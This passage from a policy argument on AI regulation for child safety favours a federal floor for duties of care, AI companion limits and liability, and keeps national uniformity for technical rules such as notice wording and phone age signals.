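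A federal floor therefore seems the better choice for the duties of care, limits on AI companions, and liability. Companies already face different liability laws in every state, so preempting only the rules for AI would do little to make their obligations uniform. National uniformity makes more sense for technical matters such as the wording of notices and the format of age signals from phones, where different rules add costs without protecting children much more. Congress could make those rules uniform and still let states go further on everything else.
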